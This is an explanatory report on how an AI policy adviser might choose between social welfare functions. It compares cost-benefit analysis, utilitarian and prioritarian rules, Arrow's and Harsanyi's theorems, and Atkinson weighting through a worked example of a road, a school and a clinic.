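# Which Social Welfare Function an AI Policy Adviser Should Use

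## What a social welfare function does in policy advice

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks possible outcomes for a society based on the well-being of each person in them. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson developed the idea within welfare economics in the 1930s and 1940s, and economists now apply such functions to taxation, climate policy and health. The simplest, the utilitarian sum, ranks outcomes by total well-being. Others give extra weight to people who are badly off.

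Governments need some rule of this kind because most policies help some people and harm others. Anyone who ranks such policies has to weigh one group's gains against another's losses, and the ranking depends on the weights. Officials now use AI systems to find, compare and summarise policy options. A system that ranks one option above another also weighs gains against losses, even if nobody who built or consulted it wrote the weights down.

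### What AI systems do for officials now

Much of this work is still gathering evidence. One example is Policy Atlas, a tool from the British research and innovation foundation Nesta. An official describes a policy problem, and the software searches more than 400 million academic works and 20 million policy documents, screens them for relevance, extracts their findings and scores the strength of the evidence (Nesta, *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*). Nesta began testing it on live questions inside government departments in late 2025. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that 40 of the users so far came from the health department and 10 from the Cabinet Office, and that other departments have since joined. By September 2026, roughly 100 people had run more than 1,000 searches, according to Nesta.

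One researcher at the health department said that the tool had saved a lot of time finding evidence, but that understanding and weighing it took as long as before. Policy Atlas and Kanders also say that the software speeds up the search and the first synthesis, and that judgement comes afterwards. The software may later help with judgement too. Nesta names options appraisal as the next stage, and its plans include a value-for-money analysis to help officials weigh the costs and benefits of competing interventions. Evidence alone cannot complete that step, because the costs and benefits usually fall on different people.

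In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Laura Gilbert (2026) uses the record of policy made without evidence to argue for new tools. One of her examples is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of 2014 that handed low- and medium-risk probation cases in England and Wales to 21 private companies on payment-by-results contracts. The Ministry of Justice forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. It ran no pilot, and reoffending data took two years to arrive. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%, which outweighed that gain, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. A good evidence tool might well have shown that the forecast was wrong. But even if the forecast had been right, the reform could still have caused heavy losses for some people, and an adviser would have needed a view on whether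 the £10.4 billion total made up for them.

Some AI systems already suggest what to do. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, reports that officials increasingly use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to synthesise evidence and propose an intervention. *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* (Medaglia, 2025) adds simulating a policy's effects to these uses. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model drafted a strategy against violent crime. Simulated stakeholders evaluated the draft, the model accepted ideas that improved the "overall satisfaction of the requirements", and the cycle repeated. RAND offers these drafts only as a starting point for human discussion. But because an idea can serve one requirement and set back another, the model still needs an aggregation rule to determine whether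 overall satisfaction rose, and the only description of that rule is the word "overall".

According to Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle applied four ways of using AI on policy documents to 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing among them. People have to make that choice and answer for it. Choosing a social welfare function, which is a rule for weighing gains and losses, is an even less technical decision.

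### A road, a school and a clinic

Suppose a region has three groups of equal size. Each person has an income of 10 thousand in the poorest group, 40 thousand in the middle group and 160 thousand in the richest group. The government can afford one of three projects. The figures below, also in thousands, show each project's total effect on a person in each group, including the taxes that pay for it.

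| | Poorest group | Middle group | Richest group | Money total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income now | 10 | 40 | 160 | |
| Road | −2 | 0 | +20 | +18 |
| School | −1 | +16 | 0 | +15 |
| Clinic | +2 | +1 | −2 | +1 |

None of the projects is easy to recommend, because none is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The road and the school take income from the poorest group, and the clinic takes it from the richest. Nor is any project a Pareto improvement on another. For example, the poorest do better with the school than with the road, but the richest do worse. An adviser who recommends only Pareto improvements could not recommend any of the projects. In practice that leaves things as they are, which suits some groups better than others.

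Cost-benefit analysis expresses a policy's effects in money, usually by willingness to pay, and adds them up. When a policy only changes incomes, the amount a person would pay for a gain, or would need in order to accept a loss, equals the change itself. The method therefore ranks the projects by the last column, with the road first, then the school, then the clinic. In its unweighted form, it counts a thousand the same whoever receives it, so the road wins because a gain of 20 thousand for someone on 160 thousand outweighs a loss of 2 thousand for someone on 10 thousand. Rules based on well-being instead of money can weigh that gain and loss differently, and they will rank these three projects differently from cost-benefit analysis and from one another.

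An official might ask an AI system for advice on the three projects without specifying a rule for choosing among them. If the system replies that the road offers the largest net benefit, it has applied cost-benefit analysis. If it recommends the clinic because the clinic helps those in most need, it has applied a different rule. The system also needs a rule to shortlist two projects, since it has to rank one last to drop it.

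The system could just print the table and leave the weighing to a minister. This is often sensible, but the minister then has to supply the rule, and building the table also involves choices. If the two poorer groups are merged into one row, the school appears to bring them 15 and take nothing from the richest. It then looks like a Pareto improvement, because the poorest group's loss has been netted against the other group's gain.

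### From incomes to well-being numbers

The main alternative to adding up money is to measure how well each person's life goes and rank outcomes on that basis. Matthew Adler sets out the procedure in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (2024). For each possible outcome, the analyst lists the things that affect how well each person's life goes, such as income, health, leisure and environmental quality. A well-being measure turns each person's list into a well-being number, on a scale that allows comparison between people. Each outcome then becomes a row of numbers, one per person, and the social welfare function ranks the rows. Real policies have uncertain effects, so the analyst treats each policy as a set of outcomes with probabilities attached and needs a further rule to combine them.

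A utilitarian function adds up the numbers in a row. A prioritarian function first transforms each number so that a gain counts for more when its recipient is worse off, and then adds up the results. Adler treats these as the two leading candidates and says plainly that the choice between them is ethical.

The well-being numbers depend on a theory of what makes a life go well. Some theories are based on a person's experiences, such as pleasure and pain. Others are based on whether people get what they prefer, or on whether they have goods, such as health or friendship, that are worth having whatever a person feels about them. Any of these theories fits the framework if it permits comparisons between people, but they can give quite different numbers. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people in lasting deprivation often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small things. A measure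 based only on satisfaction would record them as doing fairly well, so a policy adviser using it would see little reason to help them.

All of this assumes that only well-being matters to the ranking, a view that philosophers call welfarism. People who think that rights or what people deserve also matter in themselves will reject it, and Adler grants that it is controversial. In the road, school and clinic example, income stands in for everything that affects a life. The example leaves open how much well-being an extra thousand brings at 10, at 40 and at 160, and how to combine the results.

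The choice of whose well-being goes into the row is separate from the choice of rule and comes first. A government might count only its own residents, or it might also count foreigners whom its policies affect, or people not yet born. This choice can change a verdict as much as the rule can. For example, a climate policy looks very different when people not yet born are counted. The sum and the prioritarian function can each be applied to any of these populations, so the choice of population does not settle which one to use. Policies that change who will exist raise a harder problem, because the rows no longer contain the same people. In the example, the three groups are everyone who counts.

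### Why rankings are not enough

Many economists are uneasy about comparing well-being between people, and an adviser might hope to avoid it by asking each person to rank the options and then combining the rankings. Economists took roughly this approach in the middle of the twentieth century. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) describes how Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession in the 1930s that comparisons of utility between people had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", Robbins wrote. That left the search for Pareto improvements, which doesn't help when people's interests conflict. The Kaldor-Hicks test, which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers, was one attempt to judge such cases without comparing anyone's well-being.

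Rankings on their own run into trouble quickly. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the classic case, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. One voter ranks three options A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; another C, A, B. Two voters out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting goes round in a circle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the fault does not lie with majority voting in particular. He asked for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a social ranking and meets five conditions, here in the form that Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives them:

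- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the social ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become society's.

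Arrow proved that with three or more options no procedure meets all five. (He called such procedures "social welfare functions" too. They take rankings as their input, where the functions that Adler describes take well-being numbers.)

The three projects show how much information a ranking leaves out. If people care only about their own incomes, the poorest group ranks the clinic first, then the school, then the road; the middle group ranks them school, clinic, road; and the richest group ranks them road, school, clinic. These rankings produce no cycle, and the school beats each of the others by two groups to one. If the school's benefit to the middle group fell from 16 thousand to 1.5 thousand, every group would still rank the projects the same way, so any procedure that uses only rankings would have to return the same answer. Yet the school's money total would fall from 15 to 0.5, below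 the clinic's, which is relevant to any rule that takes the size of gains and losses into account.

Sen worked out which extra information avoids Arrow's impossibility. Measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough by itself, because it can show that a person's first gain was twice as large as their second, but not whether it was larger than a neighbour's loss. Comparisons between people are enough, even crude ones. If an adviser can say who is worse off than whom, a rule that ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person meets all five of Arrow's conditions. If the adviser can compare the sizes of gains and losses, they can use the utilitarian sum, which John Harsanyi was already defending in 1955 against the pessimism that followed Arrow. The usual prioritarian functions need comparable levels, comparable gains and a fixed zero, because adding the same amount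 to everyone's number can change how these functions rank outcomes.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information that allows such comparisons the most promising way out of Arrow's result. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues, however, that even when levels and differences of well-being are both comparable across people, the remaining rules must ignore a range of distributional issues. This limitation is not a reason to do without interpersonal comparisons.

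Adler shows with a numerical example what happens without a common scale for well-being. He gives four people well-being numbers in three outcomes, x, y and z, whose sums are 84, 81 and 84. He then rescales each person's numbers separately, multiplying Diana's by 400 and Chloe's by a tenth, for example. This preserves every comparison within a single life, so if comparisons between lives mean nothing, the new numbers are as good as the old ones. But the sums are now about 647, 14,639 and 8,616, which moves y from last to first and x from a tie for first to last. The rankings also change under the prioritarian function and the other main rules he tests. An AI adviser that assigned well-being numbers without fixing a common scale would produce rankings that are arbitrary in the same way, and nothing in its output would show the problem.

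Comparisons of well-being between people do not have to be as exact as the critics supposed. Sen points out that we can be sure Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we cannot put a number on anyone's feelings. He showed that this partial comparability can be stated precisely and is often enough to settle a decision. For more exact comparisons, Adler describes ways to derive comparable numbers from people's preferences, including their choices between risky prospects, though each relies on contested ethical assumptions. In this report's example, the comparison that matters most is fairly coarse, between what a thousand does for someone living on 10 and what it does for someone living on 160.

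## The case for adding up well-being

The utilitarian sum counts a one-unit gain in well-being the same whoever receives it, so rank, wealth or friends in government cannot make one person's gain count for more than a stranger's. A rule that departs from the sum will sometimes refuse one person a larger gain to give another a smaller one, and the person who misses out can fairly ask why. John Harsanyi, a leading twentieth-century defender of the sum, thought that other rules had no good answer. *Equality of What?* (Sen 1979) quotes his claim that only utilitarianism avoids "unfair discrimination" between people whose needs are equally urgent.

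Giving everyone's well-being equal weight means that extra money counts for more when it goes to poorer people. An extra thousand can keep someone on 10 thousand warm through the winter, while someone on 160 thousand may hardly notice it. Economists call this the diminishing marginal utility of money. A common model sets a person's well-being equal to the natural logarithm of their income. Equal percentage changes in income then count equally, so a rise from 10 to 11 thousand adds as much well-being as a rise from 160 to 176 thousand, and a small sum is worth sixteen times as much to someone on 10 thousand as to someone on 160 thousand.

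On that assumption, the three projects change well-being as follows. For example, the road's figure for the poorest group is ln 8 − ln 10, or −0.223.

| | Poorest group | Middle group | Richest group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | −0.223 | 0 | +0.118 | −0.105 |
| School | −0.105 | +0.336 | 0 | +0.231 |
| Clinic | +0.182 | +0.025 | −0.013 | +0.194 |

The school ranks first, the clinic a close second, and the road, which cost-benefit analysis put first, ranks below doing nothing. The road raises the incomes of the richest by an eighth and cuts those of the poorest by a fifth. Adding up well-being therefore tends to favour the poor without any separate concern for equality, because extra money does more for them. But it does not always favour them. The school costs the poorest a tenth of their income, and it ranks first because the middle group gains 40%. If the value of extra money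 falls faster as income rises than the logarithm implies, the clinic can rank above the school, and economists disagree about how fast it falls.

In the simplest case, favouring the poor in this way leads to full equality. Sen describes dividing a cake of fixed size among people who all benefit equally from a slice of a given size, and who benefit less from each further mouthful. Total well-being is highest when the slices are equal, because if they were unequal, moving a crumb from a larger slice to a smaller one would raise the total. Sen calls this result "egalitarianism by serendipity", since it depends on people benefiting from cake in the same way. If sharing shrinks the cake, transfers should stop when the next one would reduce the losers' well-being by more than it raises the winners'.

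### The impartial observer

The falling value of money does not explain why anyone should add well-being numbers, as opposed to combining them in some other way. Mill and Sidgwick took the adding for granted, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Harsanyi's two best-known arguments for it both rely on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The theory is about prospects, meaning possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, and it puts four conditions on a ranking of them:

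- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when the same chance of some third prospect is mixed into both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

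If a person's ranking of prospects meets these conditions, we can assign a utility to each outcome. Their best outcome gets 1 and their worst gets 0. An outcome in between gets 0.7 if they are indifferent between having it for certain and having a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person whose ranking meets the conditions always ranks prospects by expected utility.

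Harsanyi's argument of 1953 concerns someone who must compare societies without knowing who they would be in them. In its mature form it has three premises:

1. One state of society is better than another exactly when an impartial observer would prefer it. This observer has an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances.
2. The observer's preferences meet the conditions of expected utility theory.
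3. When the observer imagines being one particular person for certain, they rank prospects as that person does.

In a society of n people, the observer has a 1/n chance of being in each person's place, so the observer's expected utility is (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n, the average of everyone's utilities. With a fixed population, the average and the sum rank outcomes the same way.

Suppose the observer's utility is the logarithm of income. The region as it is now is then worth as much to them as a guaranteed income of 40 thousand. The road would lower that figure to 38.6 thousand, the clinic would raise it to 42.7 thousand and the school to 43.2 thousand. With the school, the observer accepts a one-in-three risk of losing 1 thousand from an income of 10 thousand because they have an equal chance of gaining 16 thousand on an income of 40 thousand.

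The philosopher John Rawls also had people choose principles without knowing their own place in society, but he did not let them use probabilities, and he concluded that they would choose to make the worst position as good as possible. An observer who applied that rule to incomes would pick the clinic even if the school made the middle group a hundred times richer. That choice is hard to defend as a rational response to ignorance. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, by Mongin and Pivato, raises a more awkward difficulty for Harsanyi. The observer has to take on other people's tastes completely, and nobody knows enough about what it was like to be Cleopatra, for example, to do that. Observers also differ in how much risk they will accept, so two impartial people could rank the same societies differently.

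### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, added an argument that needs no such feat of imagination. Its premises are:

1. Each person's ranking of prospects meets the conditions of expected utility theory.
2. The social ranking of prospects meets them too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good socially, and if it is also better for someone, it is socially better. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, because it applies before anyone knows how the risks will turn out.

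These premises imply that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. To sketch the proof, suppose there are two people, Ann and Bob, each with a utility scale from 0 to 1. Let W(a, b) be the social utility of an outcome that gives Ann a and Bob b, and set W(0, 0) = 0.

Now compare two ways of tossing a coin. With the first, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, and tails gives both of them 0. With the second, heads gives Ann a and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob b. Ann has an even chance of a in both cases, and Bob has an even chance of b, so each of them is indifferent. By the Pareto principle the two tosses are equally good socially. And because the social ranking goes by expected utility, half of W(a, b) must equal half of W(a, 0) plus half of W(0, b). So:

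W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b)

In the outcome (a, 0), Bob has his worst result whatever happens, and only Ann has anything at stake. By the definition of utility, that outcome is exactly as good for her as a gamble with probability a of her best result and otherwise her worst. The Pareto principle carries this over to the social ranking, so W(a, 0) equals a times W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob. Calling the two constants α and β gives:

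W(a, b) = αa + βb

The argument extends to any number of people, and the second half of the Pareto principle makes all the weights positive. It assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this harmless, since an ethical theory should also cover merely possible cases. The three premises together imply a weighted sum of well-being, even though none of them assumes adding across people.

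It does not follow that the weights are equal. Each person's scale has an arbitrary unit, so doubling all of Ann's numbers and halving her weight α leaves the total unchanged. Equal weights require a common scale for well-being and a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that, with these additions, the same utility function must apply to everyone, apart from constants that cancel out. Harsanyi thought that the observer's equal chances gave equal weights "without any additional ethical postulates" (quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*). But Mongin and Pivato point out that anyone can rewrite the observer's average with different weights by rescaling the utilities, so equal chances are not enough without the common scale.

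The weights can change how the options rank. In the example, raising the weight on the poorest group by 13% puts the clinic ahead of the school. Putting the road first requires nearly quadrupling the weight on the richest group.

### Do these utilities measure well-being?

Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but questioned whether the utilities he added up measure well-being. Harsanyi derived these utilities from people's rankings of gambles. They put each person's outcomes in the right order, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a step of 0.2 in utility is twice as much well-being as a step of 0.1. Suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with none have a total of 3.16. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but total utility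 is higher when well-being is shared equally. Such a sum is a prioritarian function of well-being, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem alone does not rule it out.

To close the gap, a utilitarian could argue that people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being. For any person, keeping their current well-being would then be exactly as good as a coin toss between double that amount and none. Few people find that plausible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer indirect support for neutrality. They argue that the theorem and impartiality together require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality stands out from the alternatives because it is symmetrical. That seems a weak reason to tell someone that the coin toss is a fair bet.

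Greaves offers a better reply in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that Sen and Weymark assume a fact about amounts of well-being that may not exist. People moving cube-shaped packages can all see which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the edge length, face area or volume until someone chooses a meaning. Greaves argues that talk of amounts of well-being was similarly unsettled before decision theory. Harsanyi's utilities gave it one reasonable meaning, under which overall good is a weighted sum of well-being.

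Other measures could also have given well-being numbers a meaning. Health economists ask how many years in one state of health are worth a year in a better one. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. These scales need not agree with one another or with utilities from gambles. An adviser can therefore cite Harsanyi for adding the results if the logarithm came from people's choices between risky incomes, but not if it came from surveys of life satisfaction, unless the two scales turn out to match.

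Even on Sen's reading, someone who accepts the theorem's premises and gives extra weight to gains for the worse off must also hold that people should be risk-averse about their own well-being, and to the same degree. Many prioritarians reject the ex ante Pareto principle to avoid this conclusion.

### Unanimity and fair chances

The Pareto principle has a weakness that doesn't depend on anyone's view of equality. People can agree on a policy because they disagree about the facts. Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato give a two-person example in which each thinks it 60% likely that events will go their way. Suppose, changing their figures slightly, that the policy gives the lucky person 20 units of well-being and takes 25 from the other. Each expects to gain 2 units (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25), so both favour the policy, even though the total will fall by 5 whatever happens. Mongin proved in 1995 that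 if people differ both in the probabilities they assign and in what they value, no social ranking can satisfy all the premises of the aggregation theorem.

Utilitarians can respond by applying the principle only where everyone uses the same probabilities. This suits policy advice reasonably well, because an appraisal normally uses one set of forecasts. But the theorem then supports what people would agree to if they accepted the forecasts, which may not be what they agree to now.

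In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise that the social ranking should obey expected utility theory. In his example, a government has one indivisible good to give to A or B, who have equal claims to it. It can give the good to A or toss a coin. Since it makes no difference socially which of them ends up with the good, the independence axiom of expected utility theory implies that the toss is no better than giving it to A. The total is one unit of utility either way. Yet most people would say that B deserved a chance. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal 1992) recounts the case of a seaman called Holmes, who helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot.

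Harsanyi replied that the accidents of birth and life history are already a lottery, and asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer. Critics of Diamond also point out that if tossing a coin is better than simply giving the good to A, then tossing again should still be better after A wins the first toss, so the government would never stop tossing. Epstein and Segal answer that B has by then had a fair chance, which changes the strength of B's claim.

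They also show what a social welfare function must do to respect that thought. One version multiplies the two people's expected utilities. Giving the good to A scores 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing the coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the weights must change as lotteries take place, with less weight going to those who had the better odds in the branch that did not happen. An adviser using such a function would need a record of everyone's past chances and a date from which to start counting, and the model does not specify that date.

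A utilitarian has a simpler way to favour lotteries. Drawing lots protects people from corrupt or prejudiced officials and avoids the resentment that people often feel when they never had a chance. Both effects change well-being, so a utilitarian already counts them. This argument covers most real cases, such as places at an oversubscribed school, but not Diamond's own example, in which the toss affects well-being only by deciding who gets the good. The problem hardly arises in the choice between the road, the school and the clinic, because the three groups do not have equal claims to a single good.

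### People who gain little from income

Sen's best-known objection concerns a disabled person who gets half as much well-being from any given income as someone who takes great pleasure in everything. With logarithmic utility and 60 thousand to divide between them, total well-being is highest when the disabled person receives 20 thousand and the other person 40 thousand. The disabled person then has less income and would get less well-being even from the same income.

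Sen limits this objection to people who are both worse off and less able to benefit. Many disabled people gain more from extra money than others do, because it pays for equipment or help that changes their lives, so maximizing total well-being would give them more of it. Maximizing the total is wrong if being worse off counts for anything beyond the size of the benefit, even if the worse-off person's claim doesn't always win.

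Utilitarians reply that a more equal division would deny one person a larger benefit to give the other a smaller one, and that an observer with an even chance of being either person would choose the unequal split. Both points are correct, but the observer's choice depends heavily on treating two people's lives as two possible outcomes for one person. In real life, someone else gets the pleasure that the disabled person gives up. Utilitarians could also raise the disabled person's utility numbers until they reflect the moral urgency of the case. Sen objects that the sum would then be correct by definition, and the numbers would no longer describe anyone's well-being.

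The road, school and clinic table avoids the problem by using one curve for everyone. But this means it treats a disabled person on 40 thousand as being as well off as anyone else on 40 thousand, even if much of the money goes on care. An adviser who corrects this mistake by measuring how much each person benefits from income will face Sen's case whenever someone benefits little.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the design of AI

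*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong essay, applies the aggregation theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The theorem assumes that every person and the AI obey expected utility theory, that the AI prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and that everyone agrees on at least one pair of options. Under these conditions, the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. According to the essay, an AI that followed any other rule could choose something that everyone likes less than an available alternative.

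An example from Mongin and Pivato shows how an added concern for equality can have this effect. In the first option, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 9 units of utility and which gets 81, so each expects 45. In the second, the toss decides who gets 25 and who gets 64, so each expects 44.5. Both people prefer the first option, but a rule that adds the square roots of their utilities after the toss selects the second, because it scores 13 and the first scores 12.

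The conflict is real, but in this example each person loses half a unit out of 45. The essay's warning that something will "go horribly wrong" under any other rule goes well beyond the theorem, which doesn't establish how large such losses are or how often they arise. Commenters on the essay also pointed out that the theorem assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, whereas a powerful AI might create people or change what they want. One commenter described two agents who want incompatible things and would each have a 30% chance of winning a fight. To leave neither worse off than if they fought, the AI has to prefer a fair lottery between their goals to achieving either for certain, which violates the independence axiom. This is Diamond's objection again, except that these agents could try to shut the project down if they expected to lose by it.

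Another commenter raised the utility monster, an imaginary being who gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximizing the sum would give it nearly everything. The essay's author replied that a designer could multiply the monster's utility by a small number. The theorem allows any positive weights, including this one, but doesn't specify which to use.

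## The case for extra weight on the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off the recipient is. The utilitarian sum already accounts for the fact that an extra dollar adds less to a richer person's well-being, and prioritarianism gives the worse off extra weight beyond that. Suppose a policy can help either a miserable person or a comfortable one, and the gain in well-being would be the same. A utilitarian has no reason to favour either person, but a prioritarian would help the miserable one, even if that person's gain were somewhat smaller.

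Derek Parfit's *Equality and Priority* (1997) presents the view through a case from Thomas Nagel. A family can move to a city, where a disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the child's healthy sibling would flourish. In Parfit's figures, the city gives the healthy child 20 units of well-being and the disabled child 10, and the suburb gives them 25 and 9. Each unit is a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child.

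Nagel described choosing the city as an egalitarian decision. Parfit suspected that equality had little to do with it, because helping the disabled child would seem just as urgent if there were no healthy sibling. He compared the badly off to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. People who think inequality is bad in itself also face what Parfit called the levelling down objection. If a disaster blinded everyone who could see, nobody would have better sight than anyone else, and on this view the world would be better in one respect. Parfit found that hard to believe, though not absurd. Prioritarians avoid the objection because they count only gains and losses in people's lives, and the disaster brings no gains.

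Harsanyi thought that any departure from maximizing the sum of well-being discriminated unfairly against the person who missed out on a larger gain. A prioritarian can tell that person that someone else was worse off, and that they would have had the same priority in that position. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes Adler's argument for this answer. Each person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them, and the strength of that claim might depend on how much they stand to gain, how badly off they are, or both. When one person's gain equals another's loss, both have the same amount at stake, so if being badly off carries any weight at all, the worse-off person has the stronger claim. A utilitarian can reply that it carries none, and the argument won't persuade someone who firmly believes that, but it shows how little a prioritarian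 has to assume.

### From the idea to a formula

A prioritarian function gives an outcome for N people the score

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

where w₁ is the first person's well-being number, w₂ the second person's, and so on. The function g is strictly increasing, so more well-being always raises the score. It is also strictly concave, which means that its graph bends over and each further unit adds less than the one before. If g(w) were simply w, the score would be the utilitarian sum.

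Like utilitarians, prioritarians hold that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that it makes no difference which person has which level. Their functions also meet these conditions:

- Pigou-Dalton: it is an improvement to move a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, if this shrinks the gap between them and leaves everyone else as they were.
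- Separability: the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the levels of people who are equally well off in both.
- Continuity: if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after a small enough change in everyone's well-being.

A complete ranking that meets all of these conditions must be prioritarian. The utilitarian sum fails Pigou-Dalton. Suppose four people have well-being levels of 10, 2, 25 and 5, and a policy moves 3 units from the first person to the second, so the levels become 7, 5, 25 and 5. The total is 42 both times, so a utilitarian is indifferent, while a prioritarian sees an improvement.

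Many egalitarians reject separability. If it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others, the well-being of people whom a policy doesn't affect can change how unfair the result is. Prioritarians answer by citing Parfit's remark, from another debate, that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. They think the living standards of ancient Egypt likewise shouldn't affect the ranking of two modern policies. Separability also saves an adviser a lot of work, because the calculation can leave out anyone whom neither option affects.

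These conditions leave the exact shape of g open. A common choice is a family of functions that Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970 to measure income inequality, and that Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, apply to well-being:

g(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ln w when γ = 1

The parameter γ (gamma) can be zero or any positive number. At zero the function is the utilitarian sum, and a higher γ means more priority for the worse off.

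A leaky transfer shows what a value of γ means. Suppose one person has 20 units of well-being and another has 10. A policy takes 1 unit from the better-off person, but some of it is lost before it reaches the other. The table gives the amount that must reach the worse-off person for social welfare to stay the same.

| γ | Units that must reach the worse-off person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 |
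| 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

With γ = 1, the policy breaks even when 19 × (10 + x) = 20 × 10, so x is about 0.53. Someone who would accept losing about half of the transferred well-being, but no more, therefore has a γ of about 1. A transfer of money from rich to poor can lose a larger share and still break even, because each pound that arrives does more good for the poor person than it did for the rich one.

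Favouring the city in Nagel's family example requires a higher γ. With γ = 1 the suburb still ranks higher, because 25 × 9 is more than 20 × 10, and the city ranks higher only when γ is above about 1.9. Parfit warned that his figures suggest more precision than such comparisons allow. But anyone who shares Nagel's judgement and takes the figures at face value gives fairly strong priority to the worse off.

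### The three projects again

For the road, the school and the clinic, we again take well-being to be the natural logarithm of income in thousands, and we set γ to 1, which makes g a logarithm too. The inner logarithm is an estimate of how much money adds to well-being, while the outer one is a moral judgement about whose well-being counts for more. For example, the road's figure for the poorest group is ln(ln 8) − ln(ln 10), or −0.102.

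| | Poorest group | Middle group | Richest group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | −0.102 | 0 | +0.023 | −0.079 |
| School | −0.047 | +0.087 | 0 | +0.040 |
| Clinic | +0.076 | +0.007 | −0.002 | +0.080 |

The clinic now scores twice as high as the school, although the school was narrowly ahead under the utilitarian sum. The poorest start with 2.30 units of well-being and the middle group with 3.69, so a small gain in well-being counts 1.6 times as much when it goes to the poorest as when it goes to the middle group. (The clinic's figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

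Very little priority for the worse off is enough to change the ranking of the school and the clinic. They tie when γ is about 0.23, and at that value the transfer from 20 to 10 is worth making only if it loses no more than about 13% on the way. On this scale, a government that preferred the school would have to be close to indifferent about who received the well-being.

The scale is open to dispute, however. Taking the logarithm of income in thousands puts zero well-being at an income of 1 thousand, a point chosen only for convenience. Moving the zero makes no difference to a utilitarian, because it adds the same amount to every option's total. It matters for the Atkinson functions, because the weight on a person's gain depends on how far above zero their well-being is. Here are the totals with γ = 1 and the zero in three different places.

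| Position of zero | Road | School | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| An income of 5 thousand | −0.355 | −0.015 | +0.242 |
| An income of 1 thousand | −0.079 | +0.040 | +0.080 |
| 15 units of well-being lower still | −0.0071 | +0.0117 | +0.0112 |

Only the order within each row is meaningful. With zero at 5 thousand, the school ranks below doing nothing because the people it harms are not far above zero. With zero far lower, everyone looks well off, the gaps between them look small, and the school ranks first again. This happens once zero is about 10 units below its original position, which is more than three times the distance between the poorest and richest groups. So in this example the clinic's lead over the school is fairly robust, but the school's ranking against doing nothing is sensitive to where zero is set.

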